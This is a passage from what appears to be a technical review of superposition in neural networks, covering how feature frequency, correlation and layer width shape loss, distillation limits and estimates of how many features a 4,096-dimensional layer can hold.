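Doubling a feature's share therefore roughly halves the variance of its interference. This relation assumes that the directions cover the hidden space almost evenly, which can't be exactly true if the scores differ. It still closely matched the overlaps measured in a trained network with α = 0.2.

Since the shares must add up to m, giving one feature more space leaves less for the others. Suppose one feature is four times as frequent as another, and each contributes an error proportional to pᵢ/hᵢ. If the two split one dimension equally, their combined error is 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10 units. The best split gives the frequent feature two thirds of the dimension, which lowers the error to 9.

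Trained networks make this kind of adjustment. Frequent features had higher leverage scores, less negative biases and slightly shorter directions, because with less interference they needed less filtering and less rescaling. Guo and colleagues calculated these changes for small differences in frequency and found that the loss falls in proportion to Σ(pᵢ − p̄)². The calculation correctly predicted whether each quantity would rise or fall, but overestimated by how much. The differences in frequency are not small even at α = 0.2, where the most frequent feature is about five times as frequent as the average.

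The result for lengths may not hold in general. Liu and colleagues found that frequent features had longer direction vectors than rare ones. Their networks had about one active feature per input and used a training rule that pulled every length towards 1, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Correlated features

Guo and colleagues studied a simple kind of correlation in which all features remain interchangeable. For each input, they drew the number of active features from a chosen distribution, then picked that many features at random. The distribution determines how much this number varies between inputs.

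If an average of 20 out of 10,000 features are active and the features are independent, the number of active features has a variance of about 20. Guo and colleagues raised this variance to as much as 200. This increased the critical width, as described earlier. In networks that held every feature, the loss also grew, at first roughly in proportion to the variance. The loss barely changed in narrow networks, where most of it comes from dropped features.

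The correlation between any two features in these experiments was tiny (about 0.0009 at a variance of 200), but it still matters when 10,000 features share it.

Features of real text are also correlated in groups. For example, features for French words tend to appear together but rarely appear with features for computer code. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely appear together can share opposite directions with little interference. Features that often appear together can point in similar directions and help reconstruct one another, as in the clusters and cycles that Prieto and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues used interchangeable features, which can't show either effect, so their experiments don't show whether correlations in language raise or lower capacity overall.

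### Loss and width in language models

Liu and colleagues asked how the loss falls as a network gets wider, and whether language models follow the same pattern. They used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, to control the amount of superposition in toy networks. Strong weight decay produced weak superposition, in which a network of width m held about m features. A reversed form of weight decay, which pulled every direction's length towards 1, produced strong superposition, in which all features kept a direction.

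Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, adding up the probabilities beyond rank m gives a loss proportional to m^(−(α−1)).

Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several kinds of frequency distribution, as did the squared overlaps between directions. Most of these networks had 1,000 features, an average of one active at a time, and widths from 10 to 100. The leading estimate of the critical width for these networks is about 7, so the result agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that loss falls as 1/m above the critical width.

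For steep power laws, the exponent under strong superposition rose to about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that roughly the m²/2 most frequent features can have small, nearly equal overlaps, so most of the loss comes from the remaining features. Summing the activation probabilities of these remaining features gives a loss proportional to m^(−2(α−1)). They present this as a conjecture because the actual arrangement of directions is more complicated.

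They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. For a simple comparison, they treated each token (a word or part of a word) as one feature. The matrix that produces a model's predictions has one direction per token. All of these directions had appreciable length, even though there were many more tokens than dimensions. Their mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, and token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1.

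Liu and colleagues measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/m^a + a constant for each combination of model family and text collection.

The fit has 18 parameters, 16 of them constants. The fitted exponent is a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 expected under strong superposition. Published results for the Chinchilla models, a separate family, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

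The match supports the idea that interference causes part of the loss, but it doesn't measure how many features a model holds. Liu and colleagues treated the vocabulary size as the number of features. The predicted exponent would be the same for a million features or a trillion, because the mean squared overlap is about 1/m whenever n is much larger than m.

The coefficient C depends only weakly on the number of features n. In the toy model, the total loss above the critical width is 2 Var(v) k² log(n/k)/m. With k = 100, increasing n from a million to a trillion multiplies this loss by 2.5. Increasing k by about 60 per cent has nearly the same effect, so the loss provides almost no information about n without an independent measurement of k.

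An exponent near 1 doesn't require strong superposition either. A network that held only its m most frequent features would have the same exponent if α were 2. Token frequencies rule this out for tokens, but nobody knows the frequencies of a language model's other features. Wider models also tend to be deeper, so the effect of width is hard to isolate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit doesn't identify the mechanism, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

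Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general mechanisms determine such exponents for current language models, and that superposition makes loss inversely proportional to width. They think the details of data and architecture affect the coefficients. If they are right, models with very different numbers of features should have the same exponent.

### A minimum width for distilled models

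Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose that a student can hold at most m/(p log(1/p)) of its teacher's features. The student would then need a width of at least k log(n/k) to hold them all. In a narrower student, the features that don't fit would set a minimum on the loss.

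The first test of the idea used toy networks with 10 to 40 features, where the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93. But the formula can't be right for networks this small. At p = 0.01 it allows 21 features in a single dimension, where any two directions are either identical or opposite, so a readout can't separate most of the features.

They used Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024, as a real teacher. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 possible features on the activations of three of its layers. To estimate n, they counted the autoencoder features that were active on more than one token in 100,000. They used the average number active at once as k.

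| Layer | Features, n | Active features, k | Predicted minimum width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31,006 | 234.9 | 1,147 |
| 12 | 28,665 | 218.3 | 1,065 |
| 16 | 29,169 | 249.0 | 1,186 |

These widths depend heavily on how the autoencoders were set up. A stronger sparsity penalty makes fewer features active, and halving k in layer 12 would lower the minimum width to about 610. The width depends less on n. Increasing n tenfold, as a larger autoencoder might, would raise the minimum to about 1,570 if k stayed the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarkar and Deka report about 7,400 active features for layer 8, which would give a minimum width of about 10,600.

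The constant is just as uncertain. If the right formula were 2k log(n/k), layer 12 would need about 2,130 dimensions, twice as many as the teacher has. That would mean either that the autoencoder has more active features than the teacher uses, or that the teacher holds many of them inaccurately.

Sarkar and Deka trained five students, each as deep as the teacher. The loss measures how much a student's predictions differ from the teacher's, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per token.

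| Student width | Features it could hold, by the formula | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka predicted the losses from the sum of the mean squared activations of the features that each student would have to drop. A straight-line function of this sum explains 99.3 per cent of the variation between students. However, five smoothly falling losses are easy to fit. A straight line in 1/m, which uses no information about features, explains about 98 per cent, and Sarkar and Deka's power law, 11.6m^(−0.47) + 0.13, explains 99.8 per cent.

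Every student was narrower than the predicted minimum of 1,065, so the experiment can't show whether the loss stops falling at that width. A student of width 2,048 would be a better test, because the fit based on dropped features predicts a loss of about 0.62 for it, while the power law predicts 0.45.

The loss of 0.586 at width 1,024 is also hard to attribute to a lack of space, because that student is as large as its teacher and could in principle copy it exactly, with a loss of zero. Sarkar and Deka treat 0.586 as a baseline that doesn't depend on width, but incomplete training probably explains at least part of it. Training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its loss by 2.8 per cent.

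Sarkar and Deka also tested whether linear classifiers could still detect six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. In the student of width 128, accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average, although the formula implies that this student drops 88 per cent of the features. They suggest that each broad property depends on many features, enough of which survive. They haven't yet checked whether the student loses the individual features that the formula implies it should.

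### An estimate for 4,096 dimensions

The same uncertainties have a much larger effect on estimates of n. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, the rule m = 2k log(n/k) gives about 80 billion features, while m = 8k log(n/k) gives about 17,000.

For very rare on/off features, the constant is 2 with the best cut-off and 8 with the midpoint. The leading estimate for the lowest average error has a constant of about 1. The table shows how many features each constant allows.

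| Active features, k | Constant 1 | Constant 2 | Constant 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 80 billion | 17,000 |
| 200 | 160 billion | 5.6 million | 2,600 |

The last entry is smaller than the width, so with 200 active features and a constant of 8, superposition would offer no advantage. The estimates vary so much because n grows exponentially with m/k when k is fixed. For a real layer, we know neither k nor the right constant, and the next layer may not read features with a single cut-off.

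It is more informative to fix the number of features and ask how many can be active at once.

| Features, n | Largest k with constant 2 | Largest k with constant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 246 | 51 |
| 1 billion | 129 | 29 |
| 1 trillion | 88 | 20 |

Increasing the total number of features n a millionfold lowers the number k that a layer can use at once by less than a factor of three. The layer's width therefore limits k much more than it limits n.

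### Trillions of nearly perpendicular directions

Another way to estimate capacity is to consider only the directions and measure how much each one overlaps with its nearest neighbour. This overlap is typically about 0.12 among 10 trillion random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.16 among 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions. By this measure, a 4,096-dimensional layer could hold 100 million times as many features as a 768-dimensional one, with less interference.

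But this pairwise measure doesn't account for how interference adds up. With 100 features active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, regardless of the total number of features. This exceeds the largest overlap between a typical direction and any other. To keep false alarms rare among 10 trillion features, the cut-off would have to be about 1.1, which is above the value of an active on/off feature, so the readout would miss most active features. Even with a constant of 2, no more than about 80 features could be active at once.

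Arranging the directions more carefully could reduce the largest overlaps, but it would leave the typical interference about the same because the Welch bound keeps the mean squared overlap near 1/m. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction has a largest overlap of about 0.08. At best, up to about 8 million directions could have equal overlaps of about 0.016, but the typical interference from 100 active features would still be about 0.16.

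The estimate also assumes that the features' directions are unrelated and that a network could learn trillions of features. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens with 100 features active per token, each of 10 trillion features would appear 100 times on average. If their frequencies followed a power law with α = 1, as token frequencies roughly do, the rarest would appear only about three times.
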